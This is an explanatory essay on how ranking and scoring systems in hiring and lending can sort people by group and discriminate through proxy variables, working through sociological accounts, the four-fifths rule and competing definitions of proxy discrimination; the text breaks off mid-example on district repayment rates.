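# Whether AI ranking systems sort people by group and discriminate through proxies

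## What does it mean to say that a ranking system sorts people by group?

A ranking system is software that scores people or items and orders them by score. Those near the top are more likely to get an interview, a cheaper loan, a place on a medical programme or attention in a social feed. Employers, banks, hospitals, police forces and online platforms all use such systems, often without giving the software anyone's race or sex. People disagree about whether the rankings still correlate with race, sex and other group memberships, and whether repeated ranking can create new groups.

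### From an application to a rank

A retailer might receive 20,000 applications for its call centres and be able to interview 2,000 people. It first chooses a target, the outcome that the system will predict or maximise, which in this example is whether a new hire is still in the job after a year. The designers then collect the records of past hires, both those who stayed and those who left, and fit a formula that estimates an applicant's probability of staying from facts known at the time of application. These facts, called inputs, might include the length of the last job, months out of work, a typing test score and the distance from home to the call centre.

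Suppose the formula gives one applicant 0.74 and another 0.73. That difference could easily be noise. But the software ranks all 20,000 people, and the retailer draws a cut-off after the 2,000th name. If the cut-off falls between these two applicants, the first gets an interview and the second is rejected. People chose which target to use (it could have been sales or customer satisfaction), which inputs to include, whose past records to use, and where to draw the line.

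A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, that law or ethics limits as a basis for decisions. Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in US law, is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. The retailer's formula would do this if it took points off every woman's score. Leaving sex out of the inputs prevents that, but the formula could still discriminate indirectly. Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in US law, occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

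The most worrying input here is months out of work. If more of the women than the men in the pool have left a job to look after children, a formula that marks down gaps will mark down more of the women, even though it treats every gap alike. Whether that is indirect discrimination depends on whether the retailer's use of gaps is justified. That depends in turn on whether gaps predict leaving, whether the retailer needs the prediction, and whether another input would serve the same purpose with less harm. An input that stands in for a protected attribute is called a proxy, though accounts differ on whether correlation alone is enough to make it one.

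### Social sorting

These legal categories start from a decision about one person, whereas sociologists have mostly started from the population and came to ranking through the study of surveillance. *Surveillance as Social Sorting* (Lyon, 2005) argued that organisations gather personal data chiefly to classify people, and that the usual worry about individual privacy misses this. Social sorting means dividing a population into categories whose members then receive different treatment and different chances in life.

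Lyon's main example is marketing. A firm called Compusearch divided Canada by neighbourhood into groups, from "Urban Elite" to "Rural Downscale", and divided those groups into smaller clusters. One cluster, "The Affluentials", held executive families in expensive houses. Another, "Big City Stress", held some of the poorest urban districts, and its official description mentioned unemployment, lone parents and an "ethnic" presence. Marketers matched the clusters to postal codes, gave the promising ones special deals and good after-sales service, and gave the rest less information and worse service. They could do this without looking at any individual customer's ethnicity. But the same industry also sorted people by ethnicity. Lyon reports that the American data broker Acxiom matched names against demographic data to tag customers as Black, Jewish or Japanese.

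Lyon (2007) calls sorting an ancient and perhaps inevitable human activity, and does not treat it as a conspiracy or as bad in itself. It may be innocent in a given case, but it affects people's life chances for good or ill. Calling a system an instance of "social sorting" therefore describes what the system does and leaves open whether anyone has been wronged.

Oscar Gandy, an American communication scholar, had made a harsher argument in *The Panoptic Sort* in 1993. The title refers to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates behave because a guard in the central tower might be watching. Gandy wrote about a commercial version, in which companies identify, classify and assess people. *Lessons From The Panoptic Sort* (Crawford, 2022) quotes his definition of the panoptic sort as a process that "sorts individuals on the basis of their estimated value or worth". Gandy also held that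 every classification includes an assessment, whether or not anyone states it. That looks too strong as a claim about all classification, since a postal district groups addresses without rating them, but it is true of ranking systems because they work by giving each person a score, which is an assessment.

Gandy also points out that the categories that matter may be ones that nobody outside the company has heard of. Virgilio (2022), in *A Turn to Gandy From Inside The Panoptic Sort*, highlights a passage about people who neither chose to belong to a constructed class nor know that they do. In *The Panoptic Sort*, the Annenberg School for Communication's question-and-answer piece for the book's second edition, Gandy complains that people treat privacy as an individual concern when many of the threats come through groups that algorithms have identified. Someone rejected for belonging to an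 unnamed cluster, such as applicants with short commutes and two recent employers, would not know whom to compare notes with, whereas a woman whom the retailer rejects can at least suspect that her sex played a part and talk to other women.

### Scores that judge conduct

The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy give the most detailed account of how scoring could produce groups of its own. They start from Max Weber's definition of a class as a set of people whose life chances share a common cause, their position in a market. In *Classification Situations* (2017, first published in 2013), they add that a formal scoring procedure now often assigns that position. They call a position assigned this way a classification situation if it affects the person's life chances. Their main case is consumer credit in the United States.

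Fourcade and Healy distinguish whether people are in a market at all from where they are placed within it. Redlining, the practice of refusing loans or other services to whole neighbourhoods, usually on account of race, kept people out altogether. Congress banned it in housing in 1968 and in lending in 1974. Credit scoring then spread, with official support, as an objective alternative based on a person's own file. In *Seeing like a market* (2017), Fourcade and Healy describe the credit score as partly an unanticipated consequence of the effort against discrimination, because lenders who could no longer use race, sex or marital status had reason to collect detailed records of how individuals spent, saved and repaid.

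People who build scores still defend them this way, saying that a score judges what someone has done and ignores what group they belong to. Fourcade and Healy accept much of this defence. They write that credit categories are by design not built from race and gender, and access to finance did widen. Between 1989 and 2007 the share of American households with a bank account rose from 85% to 92%, and from 56% to 75% among the poorest fifth. But the terms changed, as banks and lenders set separate prices for the poorer people they had let in. A lender that can grade risk finely doesn't need to turn risky customers away, because it can charge them more. Payday lenders, who advance money against the next wage, typically charged annualised rates above 400%, and their borrowers needed a bank account to qualify.

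Two things weaken the defence. First, the recorded conduct is not spread evenly across groups. Fourcade and Healy note that a scoring rule which is neutral on its face can still affect groups differently for this reason, and they cite Federal Reserve work from 2007 which found worse credit outcomes for minorities even after accounting for other differences. Second, a credit file records a late payment but not the reason for it. It shows the same individual choice for a borrower who forgot to pay and for one who had just lost a job and had no savings. The score does rest on behaviour, but some causes of that behaviour are more common in some groups than in others.

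*The Ordinal Society* (2024) extends the argument well beyond credit. Fourcade and Healy use the title for a society that automatically ranks and matches people in most areas of life and treats the results as justified because they come from measurement. They call the outcome "rationalized stratification". Stratification is the concentration of different groups in different positions, whatever the cause, and it becomes rationalized when the numbers make each position look earned. People whom the systems classify favourably find life convenient and feel that this is somehow morally right, while those classified unfavourably get harsher treatment, which also seems morally right.

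Reviewers have challenged a weak point in this argument. Chorev (2025), in *Symposium on The Ordinal Society*, sees an unresolved tension between saying that the ordinal society is new, and so should create new kinds of inequality, and saying that its fault is to reproduce the old kinds. *Every Relevant Detail*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, asks whether the problem is the rationalization or the stratification. The reviewer argues that if a digital system recreates racial inequality, it is unjust for the same reason the analogue version was, and the novelty of the ranking adds nothing to the complaint.

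Fourcade and Healy's reply in the symposium makes a point that is useful whether or not one accepts the larger theory: a continuous score becomes a category as soon as someone sets a threshold on it. "Gifted" children are those who score above a line on an IQ test, and "prime" borrowers and the retailer's interviewees are likewise defined by a cutoff. Some of these categories will closely match race or sex, and others will cut across both. Fourcade and Healy say that whether a category frees or constrains people has to be studied case by case, which seems right. The sociology explains how scoring can create groups, but it does not show that any particular system has created one, or that the resulting group lines up with a protected attribute.

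### Fitness, and the comparison with eugenics

Ranking applicants means treating some as fitter than others, and the word "fitter" has a bad history. In judging a ranking system, fitness should mean only suitability for a stated purpose. An applicant may be poorly suited to a year in a call centre and very well suited to driving a lorry at night, but neither prediction measures the person's worth.

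Critics suspect that systems that sort people in the narrow sense also end up sorting them in a broader one. Eugenics, which Francis Galton named in 1883, was a programme for breeding a better population. Eugenicists held that people differ in hereditary worth, and wanted the "fit" to have more children and the "unfit" to have fewer or none. Physiognomy is the much older practice of reading character from the face and body. Virgilio comes close to comparing ranking systems to these practices, and argues that prediction from past data reduces people to an essence, as racial classification does, and that digital media extend this treatment to everyone they capture. In a passage that Virgilio quotes, Gandy describes poor people of colour as being handled as "broken material or damaged goods".

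Physiognomy is the easier half of the comparison to test. A critic would have to show that a system infers an inner quality from bodily appearance, and that there is no good evidence linking the two. An obvious candidate is software that is supposed to detect sadness, anger or distraction in workers' fleeting facial expressions, which Crawford mentions as a recent addition to workplace surveillance. The retailer's formula is not a candidate because it doesn't analyze faces.

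The comparison with eugenics requires much more. The people using the score would have to treat it as a measure of general worth, regard that worth as inborn, and use the ranking to decide which kinds of people should flourish or have children. Credit scoring mostly doesn't meet these conditions. A credit score changes with conduct, so a borrower with a low score can in principle raise it, whereas inborn worth would be fixed. People's commercial value also doesn't necessarily match their supposed merit. Fourcade and Healy point out that companies may pay a great deal for lists of people with gambling problems, who would score badly on any scale of trustworthiness.

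But part of the worry is justified. The same article describes "off-label" uses of credit records, in which employers and landlords consult them to decide whom to hire or house. People then start to treat a number made for one purpose as a general mark of character, and because losing a job or a flat hurts the next score, a low position becomes hard to leave. This is a real shift from judging fitness towards judging worth, and it happens without any theory of heredity. Galton's part in inventing correlation and regression does not show what a hiring system does to its applicants, although people sometimes cite it as if it tainted every model that uses those methods.

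### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who says that a ranking system sorts people by group could mean any of the following.

- Scores differ between groups on average. The retailer can check this by comparing men's and women's scores, or the shares of each who get interviews.
- The system relies on group-linked information. Checking this means finding out what moves the score, for instance by changing a detail that signals a person's group and has no bearing on the job.
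- The system creates or entrenches groups. This is a claim about what happens over time, so a single ranking cannot settle it. The evidence would have to show people's positions hardening, or a new category coming to shape their later chances, as a result of the ranking itself.

People often switch between these meanings, which matters because one can be true when another is false. Suppose the retailer's formula marks down graduates of women's colleges, but the women in the pool have longer job histories, which raise their scores. Men and women could then have equal average scores even though the formula penalises a signal of sex. Or suppose a system labels applicants "stable" or "unstable" at equal rates across race and sex, and other employers then buy the labels. There is no average gap between protected groups and no proxy for them, but the labels have created a new group of people whom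 employers keep turning down.

If men's and women's scores differ on average, some input or combination of inputs must also differ between men and women. So if "relies on group-linked information" meant only that an input correlates with sex, it would be true whenever there was an average gap. To be a separate accusation, it must mean something stronger about why the input is included or what it contributes to the score.

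### How a small gap grows at the cut-off

How large an average gap appears depends on where the employer sets the cutoff score, even though average gaps look like the simplest of the three to measure. Suppose the retailer's 20,000 applicants fall into two groups of 10,000, A and B. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread, and the mean for A is 0.2 standard deviations above the mean for B. This difference is small. A randomly chosen member of A would score higher than a randomly chosen member of B about 56% of the time.

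The selection ratio is the share of a group's members who are selected, divided by the share selected in the group with the highest selection rate. The results below use a single cut-off for everyone.

| Share of all applicants selected | Selected from A | Selected from B | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 5,398 | 4,602 | 0.85 |
| Top 10% | 1,174 | 826 | 0.70 |
| Top 1% | 126 | 74 | 0.59 |

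The applicants, the scores and the formula are the same in every row. The ratio falls because of the shape of the bell curve. The curves cross at the midpoint between the two means, so applicants with that score are equally likely to come from A or B. Above that score, the curve for B thins out faster, and at the cut-off for the top 1% there are about 1.6 applicants from A for every one from B.

American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for such ratios. Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). In the example, the retailer passes comfortably when it selects half the applicants and fails when it selects a tenth, with the threshold at a little under a third. A company could therefore go from passing to failing just by having fewer vacancies.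 The ratio is still useful as a rough measure, although the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026).

The four-fifths test has weaknesses as a measurement, though. It compares selection rates, and the same gap can almost disappear when rejection rates are compared instead. When the retailer selects the top 1%, for example, it rejects 98.7% of A and 99.3% of B. The test is also unreliable when few people are selected. If an employer makes 20 hires from two large, equal groups with identical scores, chance alone will produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about half the time, and 12 to 8 already gives a ratio of 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold. A failed test is a reason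 to examine how the system works, but it doesn't show whether the system relied on a proxy or whether the gap is justified.

### Rankings without a cut-off

Many rankings, such as the list of candidates a recruiter gets from a jobs site, include everyone but give them different amounts of exposure. Exposure is the attention that a position in a ranking receives, and it falls steeply from the top down. Research on search engines commonly sets it at 1/log₂(1 + rank), which gives the first six positions values of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36.

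If a list has six candidates, with three from group A in ranks 1 to 3 and three from group B in ranks 4 to 6, mean exposure is 0.71 for A and 0.39 for B. Members of B therefore get about 55% of the attention that members of A get. This gap depends only on rank, so it would be the same whether the candidates' scores were far apart or were 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85, which are too close for the order to matter to a sensible recruiter. Alternating the groups, with A in ranks 1, 3 and 5, narrows the gap to 0.63 against 0.47 but does not close it, because one group still has to hold the top rank.

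An unequal split on one list of six candidates proves very little, but the same split across thousands of searches would mean that recruiters regularly see one group before the other. If the site counts recruiters' clicks as a sign of quality when it computes the next ranking, the candidates at the top will get more clicks partly because they were already ranked there.

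## When does a neutral variable count as a proxy for race or sex?

The call-centre retailer's formula takes points off for months out of work, and more of the women than of the men in the pool have gaps. Whether that makes a gap a proxy for sex depends on whose definition one uses. Nearly everyone condemns proxy discrimination, but as Tschantz (2022) observes in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, they disagree about what it is. Even in everyday use, "proxy" has two senses. Saying that postcode is a proxy for race in lending may mean only that the two correlate, but saying that a credit model uses postcode as a proxy for race is a claim about how the model works.

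### The parts that definitions share

Tschantz breaks the published definitions down into a few relationships between an input, a protected attribute and a score. The most basic is capacity, which is how accurately someone could infer the attribute from the input. Suppose half of the retailer's past hires were women, and 30% of the women and 10% of the men had been out of work for more than a year. Three-quarters of the people with a long gap would then be women. But most of the women would have no such gap, so guessing sex from gaps alone would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The gap therefore has only a little capacity to serve as a proxy for sex.

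A system may never use its inputs' capacity to predict race or sex. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, give the example of a set of face photographs. Modern software could probably predict skin colour from them, but a system that uses the photographs doesn't necessarily sort people by skin colour. Tschantz therefore adds use as a separate element, meaning that the input has to help produce the score.

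Most discussions also assume that the system can't access the protected attribute. Tschantz calls this condition "target unused", where the "target" is the attribute the proxy stands in for, not the outcome the system predicts. The condition isn't strictly necessary, since a formula could deduct points for being a woman and then deduct more for employment gaps because they suggest that the applicant is a woman. Another element is an effect on outcomes, where scores or selections end up associated with sex. When Tschantz wrote, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's policy was to bring disparate impact cases only when the disparity appeared in the overall result of a selection process.

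All of these can hold at once without being connected. The retailer's formula might use gaps and might also select fewer women, while the whole shortfall comes from the typing test. So Tschantz adds second-order relations, in which one relationship brings about another:

- The use of gaps is consequential if it causes the shortfall. The retailer could check by running the same formula with every applicant's gap set to the average, and seeing whether the shortfall shrinks.
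- The use is capacity-induced if the formula uses gaps because they carry information about sex.
- Gaps substitute for sex if the formula uses them because it cannot use sex.

Capacity-induced use and substitution usually occur together, but capacity-induced use can occur without substitution. Some fitting methods give weight to every input that correlates with the outcome. Such a method would use gaps for what they reveal about sex even if sex were also an input, in which case the gaps would not be substituting for it.

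There is no natural threshold for how strongly an input must predict race or sex to count as a proxy, partly because a correlation depends on the population. Tschantz imagines an input that has no correlation with the attribute worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. It is hard to say whether that input is a proxy if a vendor markets the software worldwide but most of the customers are in Atlanta. An input can also predict an attribute better in combination with other inputs. For example, the language people speak at home predicts whether they are immigrants much better once one knows which country they live in.

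A definition based only on correlation also covers cases that nobody should worry about. The result of a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin variant correlates with race, so under that definition it would be a proxy for race even when a doctor uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia. Yet the test result is much more closely related to the disease than either is to race. Tschantz seems right that it is odd to call the test a proxy for race here, and odder still to call its use discrimination.

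### Three formal definitions

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta and colleagues (2017) require both capacity and use, and look for them in a model's intermediate calculations. A calculation is a proxy if its result perfectly predicts the protected attribute, and the model uses the proxy if that result affects the final output. This approach suits machine learning, where a proxy may be a combination of inputs that each look neutral.

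The definition is strict because it requires the proxy and the protected trait to predict each other. Tschantz gives the example of a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. The locker room is a proxy for sex because each predicts the other. The locker number is not, because it reveals a person's sex but can't be guessed from it. Datta and colleagues reply that a model could compute the locker room from the number, and that the locker room would then be the proxy. A degree from a women's college also fails the strict test, because most women don't have one. Datta and colleagues offer a graded version for imperfect proxies, but it still requires prediction in both directions.

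Kilbertus, Hardt and colleagues (2017) hold that statistics about who gets which prediction cannot conclusively settle whether a system is fair, and they define proxies by causes instead. They start from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. A proxy is a descendant of the protected attribute in this graph that "we choose to label as a proxy". The choice is part of the definition, so some of the question goes back to people at the outset. Proxy discrimination then occurs if, for some score *s* and some pair of values *p* and *p′* of the proxy *P*,

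Pr(score = *s* | do(*P* = *p*)) ≠ Pr(score = *s* | do(*P* = *p′*)).

The do(…) notation means setting a value from outside, as in an experiment, rather than observing people who already have it. Anything that depends on *P* can then change too. Datta and colleagues instead test for influence by changing one input and holding all the others fixed.

This difference can change whether an auditor finds proxy discrimination. Weerts and colleagues describe a model that screens applicants for a programming job and gives heavy weight to years of programming experience but almost none to university subject. People who study software engineering start programming earlier and so have more experience. Changing only an applicant's subject hardly moves the score, but letting experience change with it moves the score a lot. On the causal definition, then, the model may well discriminate by proxy through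 university subject, even though it gives subject almost no direct weight.

Tschantz objects that a proxy doesn't have to be an effect of the thing it stands for. An employer that wants to avoid workers with high medical costs could favour applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health contributes to both low medical costs and willingness to gather carts, but neither of these causes the other.

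*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) treats proxy discrimination as a subset of disparate impact. A neutral practice counts as proxy discrimination when its usefulness to the decision maker comes "at least in part" from the disparate impact itself. In Tschantz's terms, such use is capacity-induced.

Suppose the retailer's records show that 40% of the women and 30% of the men left within a year, and that within each sex, people with long gaps left exactly as often as people without them. Given the figures above, 37.5% of all the people with long gaps left, against 34.4% of the rest. A formula that isn't given people's sex will therefore rank those with long gaps lower. This is proxy discrimination, because gaps improve the formula's predictions only by indicating who is more likely to be a woman. If the retailer gave the formula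 everyone's sex, gaps would no longer improve its predictions. If gaps had instead predicted leaving equally well among women and among men, the harm to women would have been what Prince and Schwarcz call "fortuitous", and the case would be ordinary disparate impact.

The definition covers both deliberate and accidental discrimination. A lender that refused to serve Black neighbourhoods in order to avoid Black customers found the harm useful because excluding them was its goal. The retailer finds the harm useful because it improves a prediction, and may never learn why it does.

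### Statistics, history or intention

Hellman (2025), in *Why the Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts accounts of what makes an input a proxy into three families. In statistical accounts, it depends on how the input, the attribute and the predicted outcome are related in the data. These include plain correlation and the Prince and Schwarcz definition. In historical accounts, it depends on whether past discrimination is behind the link, and in intentional accounts, on what the decision maker was trying to do. Hellman tests the accounts on the same few cases.

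In an example from Prince and Schwarcz, a life insurer's software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, and it would probably stop predicting claims if the model controlled for genetics. It is therefore a proxy for genetic information. But Prince and Schwarcz argue that it is probably not a proxy for race, even if Black customers bear most of the cost, because it would predict claims just as well if the model controlled for race. So the same input in the same model can be a proxy for one protected trait but not another. Hellman simplifies the example to a support group for people with a particular genetic disease.

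Hellman's next case is unintentional redlining. A bank trains a model to predict repayment without data on race, the model relies on postcode, and Black and Latino borrowers disproportionately lose access to loans. Hellman argues that the Prince and Schwarcz definition misses this case because postcode also tracks wealth and income, and so would still predict repayment after controlling for race. She reads the definition as requiring that an input's predictive power come only from its link with the protected attribute, but Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part". Under that wording, the bank is discriminating by proxy if any of postcode's predictive power comes from its link with race. This weakens Hellman's objection but doesn't remove it, because if wealth and income explained all of that predictive power, the bank wouldn't meet the definition, and many people would still call what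 it did redlining.

Historical accounts apply easily to the bank. Hellman once proposed, and then criticised, a version on which an input is a proxy if it correlates with the attribute because of a history of discrimination or injustice. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson of Claremont McKenna College defends a related theory in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025). As Hellman describes it, a feature is a proxy when its use picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with acts of discrimination against the protected group. Johnson doesn't require any correlation today, and calls the focus on correlation a "red herring". Suppose officials once drew a district's boundary to mark off Black residents, but the district's population now matches the rest of the city. On Johnson's theory, a bank that still refused loans inside the old boundary could be using a proxy for race, even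 though postcode would no longer predict race.

The support group is harder for this family of accounts to explain. People with a genetic disease would seek each other out even in a society that had never discriminated against them, so these accounts can't appeal to a history of discrimination. Pregnancy looks like another counterexample. Its link with sex doesn't come from discrimination, yet in the *Dekker* case, which Weerts and colleagues discuss, the Court of Justice of the European Union regarded pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex.

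Intentional accounts come from American constitutional law. Massachusetts gave military veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. When the Supreme Court decided *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* in 1979, the armed forces excluded women from most positions and 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference was disparate treatment of women only if the legislature adopted it "because of" its effect on them, and not merely in spite of it. In Hellman's terms, veteran status is a proxy for sex only if someone chose it for its correlation with sex.

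| Case | Correlation alone | Prince and Schwarcz | Historical | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support group for a genetic disease | Catches | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Unintentional redlining by postcode | Catches | Misses, on Hellman's reading | Catches | Misses |
| Veterans' preference | Catches | Misses* | Catches* | Misses |

The asterisks mark inferences, because Hellman doesn't assess those two combinations. If Massachusetts only wanted to reward military service, it gained nothing from the harm to women as such, so Prince and Schwarcz's condition isn't met. The historical account seems to apply because the military's exclusion of women explains why nearly all veterans were men.

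If correlation alone makes a variable a proxy, every case in the table counts, but so does the sickle cell test. The intentional account covers none of these cases, because nobody in them set out to exclude the group. It would cover the lenders who deliberately drew lines around Black neighbourhoods, but it would exclude almost all proxies in machine learning, where people rarely instruct a system to find them.

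American law is also unsettled on whether intention alone makes the use of a proxy unlawful. Some universities might now favour applicants who would be the first in their family to graduate, partly to admit more Black and Latino students. In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote in a memorandum to federal agencies that neutral criteria that function as proxies are unlawful if an institution adopts them intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. Scholars disagree about whether the Constitution forbids adopting neutral criteria with that intention.

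### Treating the proxy as if it were the attribute

Hellman doesn't think more counterexamples would settle which family of definitions is right, because each matches a way people use the word "proxy". She distinguishes a descriptive sense, in which a proxy is an input with some connection to an attribute, from a normative one. Calling an input a proxy in the normative sense means that people should treat it as if it were the protected attribute when they judge a decision.

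On this view, whether a trait counts as a proxy determines how strong the justification for using it must be. An employer that marks down graduates of women's colleges would have to justify that as strictly as if it had marked down women. If attending such a college counted as a neutral trait, the employer would need a weaker justification, and only if the rule disadvantaged women. Using a proxy isn't automatically wrong, because even openly using race or sex is occasionally justified.

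Whether an input should count as a proxy depends on what the label is for. Hellman illustrates this with voting. If a club member who can't attend a meeting authorises a friend to vote on her behalf, the friend is her proxy. Suppose instead that the club's president can pick anyone to cast the absent member's vote. The club may call that person a proxy, but nobody should treat the vote as hers, because voting is supposed to express the voter's own choice. Similarly, we can't say which inputs to treat as race without saying what is wrong with using race.

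Hellman divides this question into two disputes. To discriminate is to treat someone worse because of a feature she has or seems to have, and people disagree about what "because" means. Hellman imagines Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a factor in hiring but unconsciously sees Jamal as less qualified because Jamal is Black, and hires Jane, who is white. Jack has discriminated by race if discrimination depends on what caused his decision, but not if it depends on the reasons he himself acts on. On the reasons view, software almost never uses proxies, since it has no reasons of its own. On the causes view, all three kinds of account remain possible, and only inputs with no causal connection to the attribute can't count as proxies.

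The other dispute is about why the law protects some attributes and not others. Hellman argues that it protects race and sex because treating people differently by either is especially likely to demean them. On her view, an input is a proxy for race or sex if using it expresses much the same thing as using race or sex directly. She concludes that attendance at Wellesley, a well-known women's college, is a proxy for sex, because excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. She considers postcode a closer case. It is plausibly a proxy for race, but that depends on people still associating refusals by postcode with racial exclusion. She does not count a preference for first-generation students as a proxy for race, even when a university adopts it to increase racial diversity.

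This answer is awkward for machine learning, where a model might combine dozens of shopping and browsing records into something that recovers race very accurately. Nobody would recognise the combination, so using it would express nothing to anyone, and it apparently would not count as a proxy. Such cases most worry Prince and Schwarcz, who expect software without the obvious stand-ins to find obscure ones. They think laws against using predictive traits exist mainly to prevent certain outcomes, such as people with bad genetic results being unable to find work. A reader who agrees with them can accept Hellman's framework and still reject her verdicts.

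Johnson thinks we can find out what a proxy is without deciding how to treat proxies. The subtitle of *The Hard Proxy Problem*, "proxies aren't intentional; they're intentional", uses the word in two senses. Philosophers call a thought intentional if it is about something, and in this sense a proxy has to be about the protected group, but it doesn't have to be deliberate. To find out when a feature is about a group, Johnson looks at cases that feel "morally dubious" and assumes that the proxies in them have a robust explanatory connection to the group. She admits that this method is fallible, but thinks it is useful because intuitions are strongest in such cases.

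Hellman replies that this method cannot produce a purely descriptive theory. If readers judge a case dubious because they think the input should count as race, then Johnson has been tracking the normative concept. The reply shows that moral judgments may shape the results of Johnson's method, but not that her theory is false, since a moral reaction can still be a clue to a real difference. The method also seems to count against the theory, because charging people more for joining a disease support group feels dubious too, even though the history of discrimination that the theory requires is missing.

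### Are the proxies part of race itself?

In *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, UCLA law professor Gamal (2026) argues that officials have used many so-called proxies to decide what race someone is. Gamal therefore rejects the assumption behind all the accounts above, that race and its proxies are separate things.

Nineteenth-century American judges settled disputes about a person's race by looking at features such as hair texture and nose shape. Census takers were told to classify some people of mixed Native American and white ancestry by the community they lived in and their "habits of life". When Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant, applied for citizenship under a law that limited it to white people and people of African descent, an appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether he was white, mentioning his caste, religion, ancestry and birthplace. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that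 he was not, and treated this as common knowledge.

Gamal uses this history to criticize methods meant to remove racial information from inputs. Such a method needs a record of each person's race, supplied by either the person or an institution. Both rely on a shared understanding of who belongs to which race, which people built up from ancestry, hair, residence and similar features. A programmer who removes racial information from residence data therefore assumes that race can be known independently of the features that helped to define it.

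Recent courts haven't set a consistent rule either. In *Rice v. Cayetano*, the Supreme Court held that ancestry was a proxy for race in a Hawaiian voting law, even though it accepted that the two did not fully overlap. In *Williams v. Dart*, a federal appeals court accepted neighbourhood and arrest history as plausible proxies in a dispute over bail in Chicago, but hesitated over pending criminal charges, which also correlate with race. Another appeals court found that a ban on dreadlocks was not a proxy for racial discrimination because people can change their hairstyle, although they can also change their neighbourhood, which the *Williams* court accepted as a plausible proxy. Gamal concludes that choosing a definition is a moral and political act, and that programmers now make this choice whenever they delete postcodes from a dataset but leave other correlated inputs in.

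The argument is strongest for ancestry and hair, and weaker for postcode or income. If a Black family moves to a white suburb, no form that a bank sees will list them as white as a result. A defender of the argument could appeal to what the philosopher Lily Hu, whom Hellman discusses, calls a "thick constructivist" view. On this view, some of the correlations that software finds reveal what being Black socially consists in. The argument casts doubt on any claim that what remains after the subtraction is free of race, but whichever view is right, an auditor can still measure how well postcode predicts the race that people report.

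Hellman has a practical way around part of this dispute. When an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, using a wheelchair could be seen as a proxy for disability or as an aspect of it. If a proxy should be treated as if it were the attribute, the employer needs the same justification either way. Hellman admits that this doesn't settle every case, because some features that a constructivist counts as part of race may not qualify as proxies under a given theory.

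### What tests can establish

Much of the evidence these accounts require must come from outside the model. An auditor can estimate capacity from data on inputs and group membership, and can estimate use by changing inputs and watching the score. Prince and Schwarcz's condition requires a comparison with a model that controls for the protected attribute, so someone must have recorded or estimated that attribute. The historical account requires knowing how a neighbourhood became segregated, and the intentional account requires knowing what the designers knew and wanted. Even with all this evidence, the auditor would have to decide which account to apply.

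Tschantz reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of race. The label fits better when more of the relationships hold and when they are stronger, but there is no firm cut-off. Nearly every useful input is at least a weak proxy for something, so research that tries to define and eliminate proxy discrimination as such must either use an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification.

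Tests can still help decide what to investigate. Weerts and colleagues propose checking for capacity and use together, and describe the results as "red flags" for developers and people bringing claims. A flag does not prove unlawful discrimination, and a model that raises none may still discriminate. At the retailer, an auditor with limited time might start with any input that reveals sex almost perfectly, such as a degree from a women's college, and check whether it changes the score. Gaps in work reveal much less about any one applicant's sex but affect far more people, so the auditor should next measure how much the difference in selection rates shrinks when the formula ignores those gaps.

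## Why does hiding race and sex not keep them out of a ranking?

The simplest way to try to keep a ranking system from using race or sex is to leave them out of its inputs. Computer scientists call this blindness, or fairness through unawareness, and Tschantz notes that few researchers think it is enough. A formula that isn't given people's sex can still rank them partly by what another input reveals about it, as the retailer's employment gaps showed. The effect can be much stronger with many inputs.

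### Many weak clues

*Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, notes that visiting Pinterest, an image-sharing site, had a small correlation with being female in the United States. That one fact is not enough to guess a person's sex reliably, but a browsing history may contain thousands of such clues, which together can make the guess accurate.

Suppose two groups are equal in size, and each input follows a bell curve whose mean differs between the groups by 0.2 standard deviations. The best guess of a person's group from one input is right 54% of the time. If the inputs are unrelated within each group, adding them up improves the guess, because the group differences accumulate while the random variation partly cancels out. The guess is right 69% of the time with 25 inputs, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400. Real inputs overlap (visits to two shopping sites may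 give much the same information), so accuracy would normally rise more slowly.

When designers delete the column that records sex, the same information is still spread across the columns they kept. *Classification* calls this redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early paper on the problem, warned that such encodings can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody recognises them. It treated redlining as a well-known case.

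Deleting a few suspicious inputs may not help much. *Classification* describes a hypothetical start-up that predicts income from DNA. Its model could work by detecting ancestry, which correlates with income in some countries, and removing a handful of genetic markers would leave many others that also reveal ancestry. But a short list of inputs chosen to be roughly independent of each other may not reliably reveal which group a person belongs to.

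### How a blind model shifts weight

Suppose a lender has equal numbers of past borrowers from groups A and B. Members of A repaid 90% of the time and members of B 70%. 80% of A and 20% of B live in district 1, and the rest live in district 2. District itself doesn't affect repayment, so each group's repayment rate is the same in both districts.

A model with both group and district as inputs would give district no weight. If district is the only input, the model predicts the average repayment rate in each place:

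- District 1: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%
- District 2: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%

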